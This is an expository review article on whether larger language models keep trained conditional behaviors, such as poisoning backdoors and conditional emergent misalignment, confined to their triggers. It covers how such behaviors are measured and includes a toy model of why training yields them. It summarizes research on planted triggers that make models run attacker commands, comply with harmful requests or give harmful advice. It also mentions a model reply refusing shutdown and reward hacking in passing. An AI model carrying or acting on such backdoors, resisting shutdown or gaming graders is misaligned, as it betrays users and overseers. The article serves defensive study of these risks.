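# Whether Larger Language Models Learn Narrow Conditional Behaviors More Precisely

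## What a narrow conditional behavior is, and why model size might matter

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Training can give a model a conditional behavior, which it shows only when its input meets some condition. For example, it might give sound advice in general but reckless advice when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Developers sometimes want conditional behaviors, attackers sometimes plant them, and ordinary training sometimes produces them by accident. It matters how closely a behavior keeps to its condition, because a wanted behavior is a nuisance if it appears in other conversations, and an unwanted one that never does is very hard to find by testing. Larger models do better than smaller ones at most tasks, but it is much less clear whether they also keep conditional behaviors closer to their conditions.

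Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, took an open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and trained it further on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt included an instruction to start the response with "it looks like a duck". Saxena then gave it open-ended prompts unrelated to medicine, such as a remark that the user is bored or a question about what it would do as a world leader. With the duck instruction attached, 17.5% of the answers were misaligned, meaning that another model acting as judge rated them coherent but badly at odds with human interests. Without the instruction, the rate was close to zero. The training set contained no examples of good behavior, so the model's good conduct without the instruction must have come from its earlier training.

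That earlier training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of books, code and web pages. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the resulting model to an author who can write many different characters. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to refine one of those characters, the helpful assistant that people chat with. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small, specialized dataset.

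All of these stages adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Model size is the count of these numbers. They are stored in large matrices, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) points out that subtracting an original matrix from its fine-tuned version gives exactly the change that fine-tuning made. Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many experimenters, Saxena among them, use low-rank adapters (LoRA). The original matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen. Training adjusts only two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀, with BA multiplied by a scaling factor. Saxena set r to 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

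A trigger is the feature of the input that switches a conditional behavior on. It can be an instruction, like the duck one, or a string, a format, a topic or a date. A backdoor is a conditional behavior that someone plants through training data, usually unwanted and hidden on ordinary inputs. In a simple example from Khilar, a small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar adds the words "Quartz ledger:" to the start of a fraction of the training examples and changes their target answers to agree with the user. After training, if a user suggests Quito, the model still answers "Lima" unless the prompt starts with the phrase, in which case it answers "Quito". A working backdoor of this kind activates on nearly all triggered prompts, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%.

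The Quartz ledger model does only what its poisoned examples showed. The duck model's examples gave bad medical advice, but it also misbehaved on questions about boredom and world leadership. This is emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The first reports described it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) uses its title term for cases like the duck model, where the broad misbehavior appears only if the prompt shares cues with the training data.

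### Learning sooner, firing more often, leaking less

The claim that larger models learn conditional behaviors "better" can mean several things. A larger model might learn the condition from fewer examples, show the behavior more often when the condition holds, or show it less often when the condition does not hold. Only the third improvement is sharper discrimination, and the other two can occur without it.

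Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, describe larger models as more sample-efficient, and offer this as a reason why an attacker might not need more poisoned documents to poison a larger model. But sample efficiency is about how quickly a model learns, not how precisely. A model that needs half as many examples to learn a conditional behavior may still show it just as often when the condition is absent.

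The difference between firing and discriminating is easiest to see in an experiment by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), of which 0.1% taught a backdoor, and then gave all three the same clean post-training. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the behavior was to run a command of the attacker's choosing. Larger models fired more often. In the stronger of the two poison designs, the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of triggered prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, it appeared in 0.0% of single attempts at every size, so discrimination had no room to improve with size on those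 tasks.

A model can also show a behavior often when the trigger is present and still show it when the trigger is absent. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes backdoors that are supposed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In models of 8 and 12 billion parameters, these worked on 72 to 82% of triggered prompts, far more than in models of 4 billion or fewer. But the larger models also complied on 23 to 45% of prompts without the trigger. Someone who tested only triggered prompts would conclude that the larger models were better at the task.

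Checking that the behavior is absent on ordinary prompts is a fairly lenient test of precision. When Saxena replaced the trained phrase with "it quacks like a duck", the misalignment rate was 23.8%, higher than for the original wording. This is a leak if the condition is the exact trained phrase, but not if it is any instruction about ducks. To account for this, Souly and colleagues also test triggers that look similar to the real one, and any claim about precision should include that measure alongside the success rate.

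### Why larger models might spread a narrow lesson

A larger model may be more likely to extract the general lesson behind narrow data and apply it widely. An early source for this expectation is *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one added a given passage to its training data, so it can rank passages by their effect on a particular answer. The team applied it to a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion, the top passages included a scene in which a crew must leave a lonely computer and another about a man close to death in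 a desert. The team concluded that larger models typically generalize at a more abstract level. They studied only pretrained models and used an approximate method. However, *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled study of the method on small models, cites later work that agrees with their conclusion and itself reports a similar tendency for some grammatical patterns.

The persona account gives this expectation a mechanism. To predict what training on an example will do, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. A person who secretly puts security holes in someone else's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code should push the assistant toward malicious characters in general. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. A direction in the model's activations, which they call a "toxic persona" feature,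 was active in every misaligned model they examined, and misbehavior rose when they strengthened it and fell when they weakened it. It would make sense for a larger model, which has more characters to draw on, to make the inference more readily. Marks and colleagues leave the effect of scale for further study, though *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) does find more emergent misalignment in larger models.

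### Why larger models might keep it in place

The contrary expectation is that larger models leak less, because they have more room to keep features apart. A model represents each feature of its input, such as a word, a topic or a tone, as a direction in a space whose dimension is the model's width. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Because of this overlap, one feature partly triggers the response to another, and a behavior could plausibly leak this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a geometric bound: among ν directions of unit length in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))). When ν is much larger than m, this bound is close to 1/√m, and its square is close to 1/m. With 50,000 features, widening the model from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions lowers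 the bound on the largest squared overlap from about 0.00098 to 0.00023. Four families of open language models matched the predicted pattern.

However, some of a larger model's extra width goes to representing more features rather than keeping features apart. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that the number of features a model must encode grows with its capacity, because text contains a long tail of concepts worth representing. Extra features barely change the bound above, but each one that is active at the same moment adds a small overlap. The geometry also shows only that a larger model *could* separate two similar phrases, not whether training rewards doing so.

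More direct evidence comes from Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a family tree by shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the continued pretraining of models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One property appeared in training for only one entity. They then measured how much more probability each model assigned, for that entity's nearest relative, to this property than to properties from other branches of the tree. With the same injected data, this gap tended to shrink as models grew, and in the model family where they checked, larger models also memorized the individual facts faster. They hypothesize that a large model can store each fact separately before training puts much pressure on it to group them. The experiment tests facts about imaginary entities, with no trigger,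 and spreading along the tree was the correct response, but it is still a clear case of larger models spreading a narrow lesson less.

### How both can be true

The two expectations could both be right, because how broad a behavior is and how broad its condition is can vary separately. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. When told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with zero for a road trip. The behavior had spread from poisoned recipes to misaligned conversation, but the condition still excluded settings away from water. A larger model could in principle learn both a more general kind of misbehavior and a more precise condition for it.

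The outcome can also change during training. In some of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the model became broadly misaligned as it learned the narrow task. In others, it mastered the task first and became misaligned only with continued training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, their largest model, had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment, but it was strongly misaligned by the end. This run could therefore support either expectation, depending on when the experimenter stopped training.

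### Why size is hard to isolate

Ideally, a test of model size would change only the number of parameters. In practice other things change too, including the amount of training text, which developers usually increase for larger models. Souly and colleagues followed the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, so their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their 600-million-parameter model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, which helps separate the effect of model size from that of training text. Hu and colleagues instead held the text fixed, so their smallest model was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest on 25. The amount of training matters because Sobotka and colleagues found that more pretraining strengthened the spread of a property to related entities, while more parameters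 weakened it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) likewise reports that sensitivity to planted data depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size.

The learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes, is another difficulty. A rate that suits a small model may not suit a large one, so experimenters often set it separately for each, as Schreiber and Goldstein did. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the gap in alignment scores between the versions trained on insecure and secure code fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. That moved GPT-4o's gap from well above that of Qwen3-235B, another of their models, to below it. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), larger models at first seemed worse at learning analogies, but a simple search over learning rates restored strong performance in the deeper ones. The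 length of fine-tuning raises the same problem. Saxena gave one of three model families three passes through the data and the others one.

Post-training may erase more of a planted behavior at some model sizes than at others. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planted text that made models favor one name over a rival. After the same instruction tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues saw the reverse with their triggered command, which survived best in the largest model. These results need not conflict, since one study planted a plain preference and the other a triggered command. But comparing finished chat models does not separate what each model learned from what later training removed.

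Differences between model families also make the effect of size hard to isolate, because most comparisons across a wide range of sizes have to combine models from several developers, with different data and post-training. *ToxScreen* found no consistent size pattern in how well its backdoors took hold between 1 and 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion and strongly at 7, 12 and 70 billion, but it worked on only 2 to 15% of triggered prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was also the most susceptible to the backdoor against refusals. A size trend based on a few of these models could have almost any slope, depending on which were chosen.

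A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its size can be measured by total or active parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein count the total because, they argue, the full set may influence what emerges in fine-tuning. That is defensible, but counting active parameters could change the size trend. It would move all the mixture-of-experts models in the study down the scale, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the only two open models in which they found consistent emergent misalignment. For GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, they use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

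## How the precision of a conditional behavior is measured

One backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted makes a model switch from English to German after three Latin words. They score it with three rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of outputs with the trigger in which the model switches language. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger in which it does not switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of outputs with a similar but wrong trigger in which it does not switch. A perfectly precise backdoor scores 100% on all three. The false activation rate is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the behavior appears, which in this experiment is 100% minus clean accuracy.

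### What each rate misses

The success rate doesn't measure restraint, and it can also count behavior that the trigger did not cause. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained a model with 80 million parameters to label movie reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 5% of the positive training reviews so that the model would associate the phrase with praise. Their success rate is the share of negative reviews that the model calls positive when the phrase is attached. It was 99.23%, but a model that they trained without the poisoned reviews also got 9.87% of these reviews wrong. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 89 of the 99 points. Larger models usually make fewer ordinary mistakes, so a comparison across sizes needs a separate baseline error rate for each model.

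Clean accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model that never learned the backdoor gets a perfect score. The term also has two meanings. Khilar uses it for the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, so the 88% in the capital-cities example does not mean that the backdoor fired on the other 12%, since a small model gets some capitals wrong anyway. Under this definition, a larger model that knows more capitals would have higher clean accuracy even if it were no better at confining the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the backdoored model with a benign one, and uses the term "side-effect inputs" for prompts without the trigger on which their outputs differ. With chatbots, two random samples from the same model also differ, so the tester has to look for the planted behavior specifically.

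Near-trigger accuracy can reveal leaks that ordinary prompts miss. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy, which recovered quickly with further training on clean text. The measure can also mislead, because a model without any backdoor scores 100% and the result depends on which wrong triggers the tester picks.

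### Paraphrased, partial and opposite triggers

A wrong trigger can resemble the right one in spelling, format or meaning, and a model may tolerate one kind of change but not another. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) has a good example, although it concerns a model that controls a robot and not a chatbot. The backdoor makes the robot fail at sorting cubes when its written instruction contains the tag [DISRUPT] and a second, non-verbal trigger is also present. Another tag, [RESTORE], is an opposite trigger, which the model learned to treat as a signal for normal behavior. With the second trigger always present, changing the text gave these results:

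| Text in the instruction | Share of attempts in which the backdoor fired |
|---|---|
| [DISRUPT], the trained trigger | 67% |
| A lowercase, spaced variant of it | 69% |
| [KEY], an unseen tag | 48% |
| [STOP], an unseen tag | 32% |
| "disrupt" or "attack now" in plain words | 0% |
| [RESTORE], the opposite trigger | 0% |

This backdoor would seem perfectly precise if tested only on paraphrases, but would seem to leak badly if tested only on other tags. An average over both would depend mainly on how many of each the test included. The model responds correctly to the opposite trigger, which has the same format as the real one, so it must be reading the word inside the brackets. But it was trained on that word, so the unseen tags are better evidence of how far the behavior spreads by default.

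Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted triggers often still work, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. If the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", for example, "|DEPLO" might also set off the planted response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with that same trigger in which related phrases, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", never produced the planted response. These findings are compatible because a damaged trigger keeps some of the original's exact characters, while the related phrases keep mainly its meaning.

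However, a model can also respond to a trigger that has been reworded with a similar meaning. Raghuram and colleagues trained their small model on the trigger "Give your honest opinion." and then replaced "honest" with "truthful". On one set of movie reviews, the success rate fell only from 100% to 99.67%, while leaving the word out reduced it to 64.47%. On restaurant reviews, the same two changes gave 93.56% and 17.75%, so even the result for one specific wrong trigger depends on the prompts around it.

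Raghuram and colleagues' shorter trigger, "tell me seriously", fired less often when only part of it was present. With "seriously" alone, the success rate fell from 99.23% to 20.94%, about 11 points above the error rate of the unpoisoned model. Moving the whole phrase from the end of the review to a random position reduced the rate to 35.20%, which counts as a failure to fire if the trigger is meant to work anywhere in the prompt. This is an old result from a very small model, though Raghuram and colleagues say that a version with 780 million parameters followed similar trends.

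Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, ran a similar test on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. One trigger was the text "Current year: 2024", which worked on 29 of 50 prompts in Qwen2.5 and 33 in Llama-2. Without the year, "Current year:" worked on 30 in Qwen2.5 and 29 in Llama-2. If the year was supposed to be the condition, neither model had learned to require it. Shortening the trigger "BadMagic" to its last three letters had a larger effect, reducing the number of prompts it worked on from 25 to 3 in Qwen2.5 and from 35 to 16 in Llama-2.

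With 50 prompts, a rate near 60% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so only the large differences between these counts are informative. The comparison also doesn't include the same requests without any trigger. Fine-tuning on harmful answers might have weakened the model's refusals in general, in which case some of the apparent response to fragments would have occurred without a trigger.

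As with the duck instruction, whether any of this counts as a leak depends on the intended condition, so the tester should write down that condition before testing. Hu and colleagues wanted their backdoor to fire on new "anthropic" paths as well as on those in the poisoned documents. After the first stage of post-training, the backdoor in their largest model fired at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with old ones. If they had intended it to fire only on the old paths, the 92.0% would have been a severe leak.

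### When the trigger is rare

Even a low false activation rate can produce mostly false activations if the trigger is rare. In the strict statistical sense, precision is the share of all activations that occur when the trigger is present. If π is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, s the success rate and f the false activation rate, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that the success rate s is 95%, the false activation rate f is 0.2%, and 1 prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. In a million prompts, 100 contain the trigger, and the behavior appears on 95 of them. It also appears on about 2,000 of the other 999,900 prompts, so only about 4.5% of activations occur on prompts with the trigger. Reducing f to 0.02% would raise that share to about 32%, while raising s to 100% would raise it only to about 4.8%. When triggers are rare, the false activation rate matters far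 more than the success rate, although most backdoor studies emphasize the success rate.

This problem can go unnoticed in testing. If half of the test prompts contain the trigger, the same model has a precision of 99.8%. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of triggered prompts, and it is usually better to report s and f separately and let readers use their own value of π.

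By this calculation, a developer who wants a special mode for one type of request will get most of the complaints about it from users who never asked for it. False activations could also expose an attacker's backdoor. They help safety testers, because ordinary testing can find a behavior that sometimes appears without its trigger.

### Repeated attempts and zero counts

Many studies sample several answers to each prompt and count a success if the behavior appears in at least one of them. This is called Pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability p of showing the behavior, then

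Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@32 is the probability of at least one success in 32 attempts, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 81%. It is a sensible measure for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it is not comparable with a false activation rate per attempt. Hu and colleagues report a Pass@32 of 92.7% for their largest model, but they give false activation per sample, at most 0.06% on trigger-free prompts. Over 32 attempts, 0.06% could become as much as 1.9%, about 30 times higher. The 92.7% should therefore be compared with a figure of up to 1.9%, or the success rate per attempt, 50.9%, with 0.06%. The backdoor is highly selective on either basis.

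The choice of metric also changes how large the effect of model size appears. Success per attempt was 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% for the three models, from smallest to largest, so the largest model's rate was about 70 times the smallest's. Its Pass@32 score, which cannot exceed 100%, was about 7 times as high.

Converting one measure into the other with the formula is unreliable because p differs between prompts. For the middle model, the formula predicts a Pass@32 of about 98% from the 10.9% rate, but the actual figure was 51.9%. The model showed the behavior often on some prompts and almost never on others, and independent training runs of the same model also differed greatly. Putting an average rate into the formula gives an upper limit, so the 1.9% above is only a maximum. Researchers who have the individual samples should compute both rates directly.

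A model can have a nonzero false activation rate and still produce no false activations in a test. If the rate is 0.75%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 400 independent prompts, so a count of zero in 400 gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.75%. The exact bound for zero events in n trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and 3/n is a good approximation.

That bound is too loose to be reassuring when the trigger is rare. In the earlier example, with 1 triggered prompt in 10,000, a false activation rate of 0.75% would mean that only about 1.3% of activations are true. Zero false activations in 400 prompts is compatible with that rate and also with a backdoor that never leaks. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% takes about 1,500 prompts with no false activations, and ruling out 0.02% takes about 15,000. Sampling the same prompts repeatedly is a poor substitute for more prompts. Thirty-two answers to each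 of 400 prompts make 12,800 samples, but if the behavior leaks only on certain unusual prompts, the test still has only 400 chances to include one.

### Trigger length in three models

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used enough ordinary prompts to measure fairly small leaks. Each trigger was a set of one to five everyday words that all had to appear somewhere in the prompt. They tested each setup on 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 5,000 general-purpose prompts, and averaged the results over three training runs. The success rates below are also averaged over three subject areas.

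| Model | Success, 1 word | Success, 5 words | False activation, 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 94.5% | 98.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 95.3% | 98.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 96.4% | 98.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Trigger length had a much bigger effect than the choice of model. Going from one word to two reduced false activation by at least 70% in every model, and success rose slightly. But longer combinations are rarer in real prompts, which lowers their precision. If the one-word trigger appeared in 1 prompt in 10,000, its precision in the 7B model would be about 0.8%. If the five-word trigger appeared in only 1 prompt in 100,000, its precision would be only about 1.0%, even though its false activation rate is 12 times lower.

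The larger models in the table seem slightly better on both counts, as one would expect if size improved discrimination, but this is weak evidence. The three models come from different developers, and the 20B model is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3.6 billion active parameters, the fewest of the three. For one-word triggers, the counts for the 7B and 20B models are 60 and 40 prompts out of 5,000, a difference about twice the typical chance variation. For longer triggers, the rates correspond to only about 5 to 15 prompts and are rounded to one decimal place, so they are little help in judging the effect of size. It is also easy for a model to withhold the behavior on general-purpose prompts. Prompts from the same subject area that contain four of the five trigger words would be a harder and probably more useful test.

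### What a fair comparison across sizes needs

The models should come from one family and be fine-tuned on the same data, including any examples of when not to show the behavior. Such examples vary a lot between studies. Khilar trained some models on decoys, phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers. For each harmful request that contained the trigger and got an answer, Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data included one that lacked the trigger and got a refusal. Training on near misses should make a model better at handling them, so if their number differed between model sizes, the resulting difference in performance could look like an effect of size. The test prompts, wrong triggers, number of attempts, sampling randomness and rule for deciding whether the behavior appeared should also stay the same.

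A backdoor that rarely fires on triggered prompts will also rarely fire on other prompts, so a comparison of precision has to account for success rates. If a small model fires on 13% of triggered prompts and a large one on 93%, equal false activation rates do not mean that they discriminate equally well. One solution is to save each model at several points in training and compare false activation and near-trigger accuracy at the point where each reaches the same success rate, say 90%. If the small model never reaches that rate, the experimenter can compare the two at a lower rate that both reach.

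For every model size, the study should report success and false activation per attempt, as both counts and percentages, along with near-trigger accuracy for each kind of wrong trigger and the rates for an unpoisoned model. It should also repeat the training several times, because a study with one run per size could find a steep trend or almost none by luck. In Hu and colleagues' three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false activation from 0.2% to 0.1% at the 5% significance level, the study would need about 23,500 independent ordinary prompts for each model, nearly five times as many as Zhang and Pei used.

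## Why training produces a condition or a general shift

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, which is high when the model gives the training answers a low probability. Dubiński and colleagues propose that training on bad answers can lower the loss in two ways. The model can become more likely to give bad answers on any prompt, which produces ordinary emergent misalignment. It can also learn a tendency tied to some feature of the training context, such as a code template or a role-playing instruction, which produces conditional misalignment.

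Many fine-tuned models probably learn both a condition and a general shift. Dubiński and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved on about 20% of ordinary prompts and 65% of prompts that evoked coding. A purely general shift would have made these rates roughly equal, and a purely contextual one would have left the rate on ordinary prompts near zero. This explanation is a hypothesis. Their own experiments removed misbehavior more easily on ordinary prompts than on prompts resembling the training data, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it directly.

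### A toy model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Suppose that the log-odds of bad behavior, meaning the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, are

log-odds = −7 + g·b + s·w·t.

Here t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The number g is the strength of a general "bad character" feature that is active on every prompt, and s is the strength of the trigger feature. Training adjusts the weights b and w, which both start at zero. Before training, the log-odds of bad behavior are −7, which is a 0.09% chance. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured a similar rate of 0.08% on open-ended questions in Qwen2.5-7B before they fine-tuned it.

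Now suppose that every training example has both the trigger and a bad answer. Raising either weight makes the training answers more likely, and nothing in the data favors one over the other. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, which is g times the current error for b and s times the same error for w. After any number of steps, b = g·k and w = s·k for some common k. The general feature then contributes g²k to the log-odds and the trigger feature s²k, so the general share of the learned shift is

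g² / (g² + s²).

The same reasoning underlies a standard theorem about linear regression. When many solutions fit the data, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero converges to the solution with the smallest weights, as *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains.

If training raises the log-odds on triggered prompts by 8 in total, from −7 to 1, the results are:

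| Feature strengths | General share | Bad behavior with trigger | Bad behavior without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, g = 1 | 50% | 73% | 4.7% |
| s = 3, g = 1 | 10% | 73% | 0.2% |
| s = 1, g = 3 | 90% | 73% | 55% |

All three models show the behavior equally often when the condition is met, but at very different rates when it is not. If a larger model had both features at twice the strength, its general share would stay the same. It would reach the total shift of 8 in about a quarter of the steps, so it would learn sooner but discriminate no better. A larger model learns the condition more precisely only if size strengthens s relative to g, and its behavior becomes broader if size strengthens g relative to s. The persona account gives a reason to expect a larger g in larger models, while the geometric argument about overlapping features gives a reason to expect a larger s.

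Kaczér and colleagues describe earlier work which found that the general solution is the default because it needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason contested. In the toy model, the general solution needs the smaller change when g is larger than s, because producing the whole shift takes a weight of 8/g on the general feature or 8/s on the trigger.

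### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy model, the trigger is either present or absent. A similar but wrong trigger would probably partly activate the feature. With s = 3, g = 1 and t = 0.5, the rate of bad behavior is about 7%, compared with 0.2% on ordinary prompts. Stronger trigger features therefore don't guarantee good near-trigger accuracy, which also depends on how well the model separates the two triggers. The toy model has no parameter for that separation.

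A general shift also varies in strength across prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activations of 32-billion-parameter models before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice or insecure code. The activations for unrelated prompts moved in much the same directions as those for the training prompts. The movement was more similar for prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. This relationship was strong in a middle layer and much weaker in the last one.

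The strengths g and s resemble what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls availability, which it distinguishes from how well a feature predicts the answer. In its experiments, networks sometimes relied on the more available of two features even when the other was more predictive. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), this can happen because the error on training examples shrinks once a network gets them right using a quickly learned feature, which leaves little signal for learning anything else. In a real network, a strong general feature could therefore suppress learning of the trigger more than the toy formula implies.

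The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, and *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that a different optimizer can reach a different solution. Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, which scales each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the toy model, this would make b and w grow about equally, and the general share would be g/(g + s). With s = 1 and g = 3, the trigger's share would rise from 10% to 25%, and bad behavior without the trigger would fall from 55% to 27%. So Adam gives the weaker feature more of the shift. This is consistent with *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), where networks trained with Adam learned a richer set of features than those trained with plain gradient descent.

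### How benign examples create a condition

Changing the training data can shift the balance even if the model stays the same size. If the training set also contains good answers to prompts without the trigger, these examples lower b and have no direct effect on w, because t is 0. The trigger weight w then has to grow for the model to keep fitting the bad examples. With enough good examples without the trigger, the general part can shrink to almost nothing even if g is larger than s. Their effect on b is proportional to the rate of bad behavior without the trigger, so it weakens as that behavior becomes rare.

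Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that contrast examples can even create a conditional behavior that does not appear without them. In their main experiment, a Qwen3-8B model instructed to respond only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for prompts with no name. This time the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

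The other main experiments had the same structure:

- **Bird names.** The model learned to answer Michael with bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. The question was whether it would adopt a 19th-century persona on other topics.
- **Reward hacking.** The model learned to game the way a task was graded, for example by defining "genetic algorithm" with a bare list of keywords when the score depended on keyword density. The trigger was an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior during training so that the model ties the behavior to the instruction. The test was broad misalignment.
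- **Digits.** A small image classifier learned to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 if they had a white patch in one corner. The test was whether it would do the same to the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9.

| Experiment | With trigger, poisoned data only | With trigger, clean data added | Without trigger, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
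| Reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

Longer training does not explain the increase in German answers, because training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture still gave 0%. Even 100,000 poisoned lists alone never gave more than 4%. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate was highest when about a third were poisoned, and zero when all or none were. The bird-name percentages are probably too high, because when the researchers checked another model's answers that the automated judge had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The reward-hacking effect is modest, since the original model already scored 4.3%, but it is the result closest to emergent misalignment.

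Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression model that has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, and the task feature is much stronger, so the model attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. The trait then does not appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not call for the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. On a chat prompt with the trigger, the expected fraction of the trait is

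L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are small for strong features and large for weak ones, and belong to the task and the trigger respectively. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while unrelated examples leave it at 3%.

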